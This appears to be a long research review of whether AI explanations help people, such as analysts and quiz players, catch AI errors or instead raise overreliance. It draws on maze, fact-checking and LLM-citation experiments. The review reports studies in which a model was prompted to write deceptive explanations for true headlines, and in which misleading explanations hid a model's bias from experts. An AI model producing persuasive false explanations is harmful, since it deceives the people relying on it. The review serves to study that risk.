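*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) collected 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, people given AI advice with explanations did not outperform both the AI alone and people working alone. In three they did, but the AI's recommendations and confidence scores were enough to achieve this without explanations. In the remaining five, they also outperformed both, and the explanation let them check the answer directly. For example, an AI that said a maze had a way out could draw the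 path for a person to follow.

By that standard, most of the explanations in this research were poor. Twenty of the 29 results involved some form of feature attribution, but none of the five successes did. The courier analyst can learn from an attribution that a phone call added 0.30 to the man's score, but not whether he is a courier.

An explanation can be persuasive, or accurate about the model, without improving people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues suspected that machine-made highlights were limiting people's accuracy, so one of the researchers chose convincing phrases from the reviews by hand. They tested these phrases in a version that also argued for the other answer when the AI was unsure, but the phrases did not significantly improve accuracy over machine-made ones. In the flat-price experiments, the explanation was completely faithful to the model and still didn't help.

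The complaint about easy tasks is harder to assess. Jabbour and colleagues tested professionals on realistic cases, and the explanations still brought no clear benefit. But clinicians answering a survey have no patient in front of them and may be less careful than at work. Johnson's experiment gives some reason to doubt that more care would solve the problem. He asked 52 people to diagnose invented creatures with an AI's advice. Some thought the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus, while others thought it was mild and that they could lose £1.50. People with more at stake took longer but accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. The experiment didn't include explanations, so it can't show whether higher stakes would make people use them better.

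The pooled data provide only a limited test of the defenders' reply. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed people to check an answer after the studies' results were known. The five successes also involved different tasks from most of the failures. Four were question-answering tasks and one was the maze, whereas many of the failures involved predicting things like reoffending or income. This makes it hard to tell whether people benefited from a better explanation or from a question whose answer they could check. If the task makes the difference, a better explanation may not help an analyst who has to decide whether a stranger is a courier.

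Their measure of success is also stricter than the advice-only comparison. Lai and Tan's heatmap raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points compared with showing them only the verdict, but it counts as a failure in the collection because people still did worse than the model. A study could also succeed by this standard because the advice was useful without explanations. To test the reply properly, researchers would need to keep the task and the AI's advice the same and randomly vary whether the explanation lets people check the answer.

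## Why do explanations persuade, and when do they help people catch errors?

In some experiments, explanations made people accept more of an AI's answers, both right and wrong. In a few others, explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers have proposed four reasons for the difference. People may treat any explanation as a sign that the system is competent, or they may skip checks that seem to take more effort than they are worth. The explanation may also give them no way to verify the answer, or it may not connect with what they already know about the case.

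### Explanations as a sign of competence

On the competence-cue account, people see that the system gives an explanation and conclude that it is probably competent, without reading the explanation closely. The courier analyst would then trust the alert about the man more because weights appear beside his name, whatever their values.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by nearly fifty researchers (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), quotes an earlier study's view that people take explanations as "a general signal of competence" and don't judge each one on its content. It also cites a study in which people trusted genuine explanations about as much as placebos that contained no useful information. Lai and Tan's finding that even randomly coloured words made people accept more verdicts fits this account. But their real heatmap had a larger effect, so the content must have mattered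 too.

Other experiments count against this account. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%, each shown with no explanation, a faithful explanation, or an unfaithful one. Neither kind of explanation raised reported trust in any of the three classifiers. Both lowered trust in the most accurate one, perhaps because the reasons looked worse than people expected from such an accurate system. For the 76% classifier, only the unfaithful explanation lowered trust significantly.

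Counterfactual explanations produced similar results. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared explanations that named a single value with explanations that gave a range. Only people shown ranges relied on the AI significantly more than people shown no explanation, and this effect disappeared when the researchers hid key facts about the case. If explanations persuaded people only by making the AI seem competent, every version should have increased reliance. But single values also increased reliance, though not significantly, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the two kinds differ.

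### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. The argument comes down to a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always reveals an error, it pays when

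*c* < *p* × *L*

Suppose an explanation reduces the effort of checking from *c*₀ to *c*₁. It changes what a sensible person does only if *p* × *L* lies between the two. If *p* × *L* is above *c*₀, she would check even without the explanation, and if it is below *c*₁, she would accept the answer unchecked even with it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it chose, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall. The table shows the main effects on overreliance.

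| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Added a highlighted route in easy mazes (10 × 10 squares) | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted route in medium mazes (25 × 25) | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted route in hard mazes (50 × 50) | Lower |
| Gave the route in words instead of highlighting it | Higher than with highlighting, about the same as with no explanation |
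| Raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 to 50 cents | Lower |

Everyone saw the AI's answer, so these results compare advice plus an explanation with advice alone. They show that an explanation can reduce overreliance, and it also seems to have made people more accurate in the hard mazes.

The written route was a list of steps such as "left, up, right, up". It contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. People did not accept more wrong answers with the list than with no explanation, which is evidence against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation makes an AI seem competent.

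The bonus result also fits the rule. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents when a correct answer pays 50 cents, but only 0.2 cents when it pays 1 cent. In another study, 76 people solving mazes could give up part of their pay to see the AI's route. They gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

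Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried a version for hard mazes that turned the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who used it accepted a wrong answer, though each saw only three. This suggests that people will reject an answer they know is wrong, but we can't infer much about real systems from it, because an AI that could mark its own mistakes could correct them instead.

A weakness of this account is that researchers can rarely measure in advance how much effort checking will take. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that the highlighted route would help in medium mazes, and when it didn't, they suggested that the mazes were too easy. To explain Bansal and colleagues' results, they similarly suggest that the reviews may have been too easy to judge alone and the arguments about the law school questions too hard to follow. Both suggestions are plausible, but researchers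 could explain almost any null result this way afterwards.

Johnson's experiment is harder to explain with this rule, because people with more to lose accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. They may have checked harder but had no good way to find the errors. If a check reveals only a share *q* of errors, the rule becomes *c* < *q* × *p* × *L*. When *q* is close to zero, even very high stakes don't make checking worthwhile.

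### Whether the answer can be verified

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check whether the AI's answer is correct.

A person can check a highlighted route by tracing it with a finger. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right. Tracing takes time in proportion to the length of the route, whereas solving the maze may mean exploring every dead end. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions can be very hard to find but are quick to check. Even in a maze, though, a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove the exit is wrong, because another route may reach it.

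Even a poor AI can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself. Her accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, which is better than either could do alone.

A list of feature weights doesn't allow this kind of check, which works for a maze because the answer is in the maze itself. Suppose another traveller has the same record as the suspected courier. The system gives both men the same score and the same weights, so if only one is a courier, the analyst can't tell which from the weights.

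Whether people can verify an answer therefore depends on the question as well as on the form of the explanation. In Fok and Weld's examples, a reader can verify that Einstein was born in Ulm from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source, but can't verify that a film review is positive from highlighted praise alone, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

Feature weights sometimes expose a bad answer, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the call to the garage. It can also be right for a bad reason, and someone who notices this may reject the correct answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she still has to work out the case from scratch.

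The written maze routes let people check the answer but didn't reduce overreliance, which shows that verification has to be easy, not just possible. Fok and Weld accept this point, since they describe verification as a matter of degree and say that a route missing its last tenth might still save enough effort to help. In this form, their account overlaps heavily with the cost-benefit one, and the maze results support both.

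### Engaging what people already know

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) examines what people think when they overrule an AI. Its 26 participants, most of whom had experience of machine learning, guessed either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or, from an online biography, what someone's profession was. They judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with the AI's answers while thinking aloud.

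They saw feature weights from LIME for eight cases. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's answer and the true answer. The researchers chose the 16 cases so that the AI was right on 10.

| Task | No AI | Feature weights | Similar cases | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

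Chen and colleagues identified three ways people came to overrule the AI. Some had a strong hunch about the answer, like the participant who ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that some trucking jobs pay well. Others thought the explanation gave weight to the wrong things. Still others saw a sign that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case.

Feature weights seemed to interfere with people's own judgement. When the AI was wrong, participants did worse with the weights than they had alone, and some said the highlighted words made them read or think less. Others rejected correct answers because they disagreed with the exact size of a weight. With similar cases as explanations, participants did about as well as they had alone when the AI was wrong, and better when it was right.

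Much of this advantage seems to come from people seeing that the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. The AI was wrong in 78 of the decisions that people made with similar cases. In 23 of those, it had also been wrong about both similar cases, and people correctly overruled it in 20. In the other 55, they correctly overruled it only 14 times. The AI was never wrong about both similar cases when its current answer was right, so this signal was never misleading in this experiment.

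This result is weaker evidence for intuition than it first appears, because the similar cases came with true answers, which gave people new evidence about the AI's accuracy that the feature weights didn't contain. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin that showed only examples the AI had got right, and found no evidence that these improved decisions more than feature weights did. Chen and colleagues' own experiment was small and had no group that saw the AI's answers without explanations, so it can't show how much the similar cases helped beyond the answers alone.

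The same signal might fail in the courier queue. Almost all past alerts were false, so two similar past alerts would probably both be false alarms whether or not this man is a courier.

### Explanations that misdescribe the system

The competence-cue account concerns explanations that people don't read. Careful readers can also be misled if the explanation doesn't describe what produced the output. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for images that highlights the areas that supposedly mattered most to the model.

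In a model that adds two weighted inputs, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the explanation, so changing them must change the explanation. The first test replaces what a trained model has learned with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. The second test trains another model on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can't learn the real connection between image and label, and compares the two models' maps. If the maps are much the same in either test, they can't be showing what the original model learned.

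According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the model's learned parameters or its training data. Such a map can still look convincing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats their warning that the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines, may look coherent although it has nothing to do with the model's decision. If a surveillance system flagged a van and the map traced the van's outline, an analyst might conclude that the system had recognised the van, even though a filter that outlines every object would have produced much the same picture.

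*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the model test depend on the task and data. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map would be. Failing a test is therefore a reason to distrust a method on that task, though not necessarily on others, and passing doesn't prove that a map is faithful. Researchers have since applied both tests to models that locate objects in images, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes.

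Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, show that an explanation can also match a model's outputs closely while hiding its biases. Suppose the courier system penalises travellers from one ethnic group, most of whom live in a few districts. An explanation that mentions only the districts could predict nearly all of the system's scores without revealing the ethnic bias. In a study, Lakkaraju and Bastani used misleading explanations to win domain experts' trust in a problematic model. They designed those explanations to deceive, so the study doesn't show how often explanations mislead people by accident.

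Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. This is right for a maze, because a route that reaches the exit proves the answer even if the AI found the exit another way. The claim is much less convincing for the courier system, because the analyst can't verify the answer from the screen and has to judge the alert by its reasons. If those reasons are false, her knowledge of the subject could make her more confident in a bad alert.

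### Is calibrated trust a false hope?

Afroogh and colleagues list the idea that explanations can calibrate people's trust as one of five false assumptions behind explainable AI. If they mean that no explanation can help people rely on the right answers, the maze results count against them. But their paper covers only explanations that people add to a complex model afterwards, often by building a simpler model that imitates it. A maze route is not this kind of explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated it, and it always exposed the AI's mistake. They say they don't know how well their results apply to explanations that show only which parts of an image or text mattered most.

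The two papers also measure different things. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured whether people accepted particular wrong answers, and tried to keep trust constant, for example by not telling participants how accurate the AI was. Someone could get every maze right by tracing the routes and still have a poor idea of how reliable the AI is overall.

The pessimism is better supported for feature weights. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such explanations did not improve trust calibration, although their groups were tiny. But some of the evidence in *Beyond Explainable AI* is weaker. The paper cites Jabbour and colleagues' finding that clinicians became less accurate when given biased advice with explanations. Their accuracy fell at least as much when the advice came without explanations, so the finding is evidence that the advice did harm, rather than the explanations.

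Afroogh and colleagues also argue that if a simpler model matches the original completely, it could replace the original, and nobody would need an explanation. If it doesn't match completely, they say, people need a further model to explain the difference, and so on without end. The second half of this argument is unconvincing. A street map leaves out most of a city, but nobody needs a second map to explain the first. The omissions matter only if they would change the traveller's route.

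They propose that experts verify systems' outputs instead of relying on explanations, which is close to what Fok and Weld want from an explanation. The maze results and the position paper are therefore both consistent with the narrower claim that explanations can improve reliance when they make an answer easy to verify, but that feature weights usually don't.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

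The four accounts can all be partly right, and most existing results fit more than one of them. But their predictions differ for experiments that change one factor at a time.

| Change to the experiment | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Add a meaningless explanation to the AI's answer | On the competence-cue account, people accept more answers, right or wrong. On the other three, they have no reason to. |
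| Pay more for correct answers when people have only feature weights | On the cost-benefit account, people check more and accept fewer errors. On the verifiability account, extra effort achieves little. |
| Keep the explanation the same but vary how much people know about the subject | On the intuition account, feature weights help mainly people who can recognise a bad reason. On the competence-cue account, knowledge makes little difference. |
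| Show similar past cases with and without their true answers | On the intuition account, the cases still help people form a judgement. If people mainly use them to check the AI's record, most of the benefit disappears. |

Fok and Weld propose another maze experiment, which they had not run. All three exits are reachable, and the question is which has the shortest route. If the AI draws only the route to its chosen exit, people can confirm that the route is open but not that it is the shortest. They predict that people shown only this route won't do better than both the AI and people working alone, but that people shown the shortest route to each exit will. A competence cue should work about equally well in both versions.

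Researchers could run a similar experiment with the courier alerts, giving every analyst the same feature weights but telling only half of them who owns the number the man called. If analysts respond only to the presence of reasons, the extra fact should make no difference. If they need something they can check, those who learn that the number belongs to a garage should question the alert more often.

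## Are written explanations from language models any better?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can explain an answer in ordinary prose. Instead of a weight of +0.30, the courier analyst might read that the man rang a number on 3 March, that a police report links the number to the armed group, and that he bought a one-way ticket two days later. She could check each statement. But an LLM could write an equally fluent paragraph in favour of dismissing the alert, and neither paragraph would necessarily describe what produced the score of 0.87.

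### An explanation for any answer

Language models can produce explanations for wrong answers on request. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) took 12 factual questions and asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, to explain why the right answer to each was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. The explanations resembled those ChatGPT gave when asked only the question. Because the researchers had supplied the answers, the explanations could not describe how the model had reached them, but a reader could hardly have known this from the text.

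The evidence available by early 2025 suggested that this problem also occurs outside experiments. Kim and colleagues' summary of it reports that LLM explanations often don't match the process behind the answer, and that people can easily get a model to rationalise false information. It adds that users can't reliably judge whether an explanation is faithful without access to the model's internal workings. Even so, 9 of the 16 people in their preliminary study took ChatGPT's responses as an at least partly faithful account of how it had reached its answers, often because the responses came in steps or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about LLMs firmly rejected that idea. The studies summarised used models that have since been replaced, so we can't tell from them how faithful current models' stated reasoning is.

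The analyst should therefore read a written rationale as a set of claims about the man, not as an account of how the system reached its score. This is especially true if one program computes the score and an LLM writes the explanation afterwards, because the LLM may have no information about what determined the score.

### Explanations compared with the evidence

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues tested whether people check facts better with an LLM's explanation or with the passages it draws on. They divided 80 people into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players.

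The first group had no help. The second read ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had retrieved. The third read a verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from the same paragraphs. The fourth read two explanations from GPT-3.5, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth read the paragraphs and the single explanation. The model's verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

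| What people saw | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% without help. Using the explanation took a minute and a half less per claim than using the passages. But when the model was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people without help.

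The near-tie in overall accuracy depends on how often the model was right. Compared with the passages, the explanation gained people 8 points on claims the model got right and cost them 19 points on claims it got wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the explanation would lead to more correct answers only when the model was wrong less than about 30% of the time:

8 × (1 − *w*) > 19 × *w*, so *w* < 8/27 ≈ 0.30

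Here *w* is the share of claims the model gets wrong. If the model were right half the time, people would score about 61% with explanations and 67% with passages.

Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but people also benefited much less when the model was right. They often chose whichever side seemed stronger, and the model could make a false claim sound well supported. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. He ranked fifth, but the supporting argument just repeated the claim and attributed it to Wikipedia.

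The experiment didn't test the verdict without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from each. With only 16 people per group, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

### Adding links to sources

Kim and colleagues made the missing comparison in an experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", a fictional LLM. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each set of four, one response gave only the answer, one added an explanation, one added three links to sources, and one added both. The explanations came from GPT-4o and the links from Perplexity, a search engine built on LLMs. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

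| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had found with beer reviews. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. People often agreed with wrong answers throughout because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

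Links alone limited overreliance best, but they were not always best for accuracy. With Theta, which was right half of the time, people scored about 53% with links alone and 51% with links and explanations. If the same rates applied to an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would score about 69% with links alone and 74% with both.

The benefit of links was also modest because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the answer right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of this difference may exist because participants chose whether to click, and more careful people may have been more likely to do so.

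People checked sources more often in the preliminary study, in about 64% of cases compared with 26% in the online experiment. In the preliminary study, they used the real ChatGPT and thought aloud while a researcher watched on a video call. One participant was asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT's answer was based on the wrong board size. The participant accepted it at first, then noticed the mistake after checking sources.

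### Contradictions as a warning

People can sometimes catch a wrong explanation without any outside source because it contradicts itself. Three of Kim and colleagues' twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. For example, one wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so something else about those questions could have contributed to the difference.

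Si and colleagues found similar behaviour when they asked people for their reasons. When people overruled a wrong explanation, they cited a contradiction 40.7% of the time. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The explanation labelled this false, but also gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx.

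This way of catching errors works only when the model contradicts itself. A better model may make fewer errors but also contradict itself less often when it is wrong, which would make each remaining error harder to notice. An analyst can't treat a coherent explanation as evidence that the alert is true, because the system may have used consistent facts about the wrong person.

### Longer explanations

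Longer explanations can also raise people's confidence without helping them recognise wrong answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an LLM's answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions that varied widely in difficulty for the models, which answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

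The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Rating answers at random gives an AUC of 0.5, and always rating right answers above wrong ones gives 1. People who read the models' usual explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from their explanations.

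In a second set of experiments, 179 of the participants saw explanations of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in the answers when the explanations were longer. But their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

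This result fits the competence-cue account better than the idea that people lacked information. The longer explanations contained more statements, but participants couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. Most participants knew little about the subjects, which ranged up to professional level. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the LLM was. A specialist might get more from a 115-word explanation.

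### Explanations that mislead

The errors in these experiments were mostly ordinary mistakes or answers that researchers had assigned. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied explanations designed to deceive in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They had GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because..." for statements that were true. 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.

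A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, a little over 40% in each case. This is clear evidence that misleading reasons can do harm beyond that of a wrong answer.

The claim in the paper's title is less secure. Danry and colleagues report that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, but they had not planned this analysis in advance. If people's first ratings were already mostly right, honest explanations had less to correct. The difference might then be due more to those first ratings than to how persuasive deceptive explanations are.

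The trivia results also need some caution, though the findings above come from the headlines. In one example from the paper, the supposedly honest explanation states that an aircraft's black box is black, while the "deceptive" one states that it is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange, so either the researchers labelled the explanations wrongly or the example contains a mistake.

When a false headline came with a deceptive explanation, people who rated their knowledge of the subject higher believed the headline more. This casts some doubt on the idea that experts will recognise bad reasons, although people who say they know a subject aren't necessarily experts. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation's reasons did not support its verdict than when they did. One sentence in the paper reports an increase in belief, but the statistical result and the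 section's heading both show a decrease.

The researchers had also chosen the explanations that read best and matched the headline most closely. The courier analyst would face a similar problem if a member of the armed group planted documents for an LLM to summarise. The LLM's explanation could accurately summarise the evidence it was given and still mislead her.

### Expert quiz players

Most participants in these studies knew little about the questions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 23 experienced players of quizbowl, a team quiz competition. In part of the game, each team agreed on a first answer and then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and a written explanation. The team could keep its answer, adopt an agent's or give a new one. Entrants to an earlier competition had built the study's 16 agents from models such as GPT-4.1,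 GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Cohere's Command-R.

Across 1,440 decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the two agents at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. Even always choosing a correct agent when there was one would have reached only 77.6%, so the teams achieved complementary performance. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time.

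Gor and colleagues report that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one game, one AI agent agreed with the team's first answer with 95% confidence. The other disagreed with 80% confidence but quoted the question. A player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more," and the team switched to the correct answer.

Clues in the question are easy to check because the players have the question in front of them. But the study was observational, and the researchers say they can't establish causes. Nobody varied the explanations while keeping everything else the same, so agents that quoted clues may also have been better at answering, or may have quoted them mostly on easier questions.

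Teams also seem to have based few of these choices on explanations. An observer used video recordings to note what teams relied on when they revised their answers. They relied on agreement between the two agents in 54.8% of these decisions, on their own knowledge in 35.0%, and on explanations in 4.4%. The teams' good results are therefore little evidence of how well explanations work without a second AI or expert knowledge.

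The players also responded to features that were poor signs of a correct answer. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested each feature separately. Quotation marks in an explanation predicted with 70% accuracy which of two explanations a team would choose, but only weakly predicted a right answer. The best predictor of a right answer was how well the explanation reflected what the question was asking, as rated by GPT-4o. Of the strongest predictors, only the use of specific evidence from the question predicted both the teams' choices and right answers.

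Newer models have replaced all the ones used in these experiments, and only a new test could show whether people are better at spotting the newer models' mistakes.

### When the citation is wrong

The analyst can check whether an LLM's reason is consistent and fits what she already knows. If the LLM cites a source, she can read the record herself without relying on the LLM's words. This is close to the verification that Fok and Weld consider essential, provided that she opens the record and it settles the question.

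If she doesn't open it, the citation may be little more than another sign of competence. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with a representative US sample, in which links and citations significantly increased people's trust in AI search, even when they were incorrect or the AI had made them up. Kim and colleagues found that links reduce overreliance, but the links in their experiment were all real and relevant, and most of the information behind them was accurate. Their finding may not hold when the links are bad.

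However, higher trust doesn't necessarily mean that people accept more wrong answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's average rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, but agreement with its answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. People can find a response better supported and still reject it if they can see from the source that it is wrong. A made-up source would also make the response seem better supported, but it wouldn't help them see the error.

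Some bad citations are harder for the analyst to catch than others. Suppose the LLM writes that a police report links the man's number to the armed group. If no such report exists, she will find out as soon as she looks for it. If the report exists but doesn't mention the number, she has to read it to catch the error. The hardest case is a report that does link the number to the group but dates from before the garage took over the number. The citation is accurate, so reading the report would strengthen her belief in a false alert. To find the mistake, she would need a second record, such as the phone company's list of who held the number and when.

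## What has been found with intelligence analysts?

Far less evidence has been published about intelligence analysts, the people DARPA had in mind, than about members of the public. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments by Hood, who works for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that analyses satellite images. Staff did a task from their own field with advice from an AI. Some saw only the advice, and others also saw statistics about how the AI had reached it.

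### Counting cars in satellite images

Hood recruited 75 analysts who worked with satellite imagery and asked them to count the four-door saloon cars in four images. The task was meant to be hard, so the images were blurry and included two-door cars and hatchbacks that looked much like the saloons. To establish the right answers, two imagery analysts counted the saloons separately, agreed on 92% of them and settled the rest by discussion.

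Participants believed that an AI agent had also counted the cars, using six different models. One group saw only the AI's preferred answer, a single number. The other saw a table with a column for each model, listing statistical weights for things like vehicle length and shadows, several measures of how well the model fitted its data, and the model's estimate. Hood had taught this group to pick the model with the lowest scores on two of those measures, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which reward a close fit and penalise complexity. In the practice example, the first group saw "4", while the second saw six estimates ranging from 4 to 26, with the best-fitting model's estimate being 4.

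| | Number only ("low explainability") | Table of six models ("high explainability") |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts assigned | 37 | 38 |
| Analysts who finished | 25 | 22 |
| Mean counting error | 6.06 | 3.94 |
| Mean distance from the AI's number | 6.01 | 5.01 |
| Self-reported reliance (1 to 7) | 3.72 | 3.35 |

Analysts with the table made about a third less error than those who got the advice alone, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Most experiments that make this kind of comparison have found little or no effect. The two groups did not differ significantly in how close their answers were to the AI's.

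The size of the effect is uncertain. The standard errors in Hood's appendix imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.9 cars. The monograph mislabels those standard errors as standard deviations, which inflates its effect size to 3.35, an implausible figure for this kind of experiment. The correct value is about 0.7, which is still large but is based on 47 people.

More than a third of the analysts quit before the end, 32% of those with the number and 42% of those with the table. Hood found no significant difference, but the groups could have lost different kinds of people. If less patient analysts quit because they were given a page of statistics, those who stayed would have counted more carefully whether or not the table helped them.

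The table also seems unlikely to have helped anyone count cars. It gave a reason for preferring one model to another, but it didn't show which vehicles the model had counted. An analyst who suspected that the AI had mistaken a hatchback for a saloon couldn't use the table to find out. A box around each counted car would have let her check the answer the way Fok and Weld recommend.

### Why random advice can't test calibration

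Hood generated each recommendation at random, without an AI agent, from a range centred on the correct count, so the advice was right on average but could be far off for any one image. This let him measure accuracy and reliance separately, but it means the experiment can't test calibrated trust.

Suppose an analyst makes her own count *H*, sees the AI's number *A*, and answers with a mixture of the two, (1 − *w*)*H* + *wA*. If both counts are right on average and their errors are independent, with variances σ²_H and σ²_A, the mixture is most accurate when

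*w* = σ²_H / (σ²_H + σ²_A)

The worse she is at counting compared with the AI, the more weight she should give its number. An explanation might help her choose *w* in general. But the error in each number was random, so even an ideal reader of the table's statistics could not have learned from them when to reject the advice. They gave no sign that the AI was close on the second image and far off on the third. The explanation was also not faithful, because no model had produced the number.

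Hood reports a simulation in which the advice was uncorrelated with the true counts. This is hard to reconcile with advice centred on the truth, which should be higher for images with more cars. The correlation could vanish only if the random errors were much larger than the differences between images, in which case the advice was nearly worthless.

His measure of reliance, the distance between a person's answer and the AI's number, has a different weakness. Because participants gave no answer before they saw the advice, the measure can confuse reliance with counting skill. If two analysts both ignored the AI, the better counter would still appear to rely on it more, because their answer would be closer to the truth and therefore, on average, closer to advice scattered around it. The analysts with the table were about one car closer to the AI's number, which could be chance or could reflect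 their better counting. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the table left reliance unchanged.

They may have counted better because six conflicting estimates made the AI look unreliable. Someone who sees models disagree by a factor of six may decide to count carefully herself, while a single "4" gives her less reason to check. If so, the table worked as a warning, and simply saying that the AI was unsure might have helped as much, though Hood didn't test this.

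### When analysts choose the display

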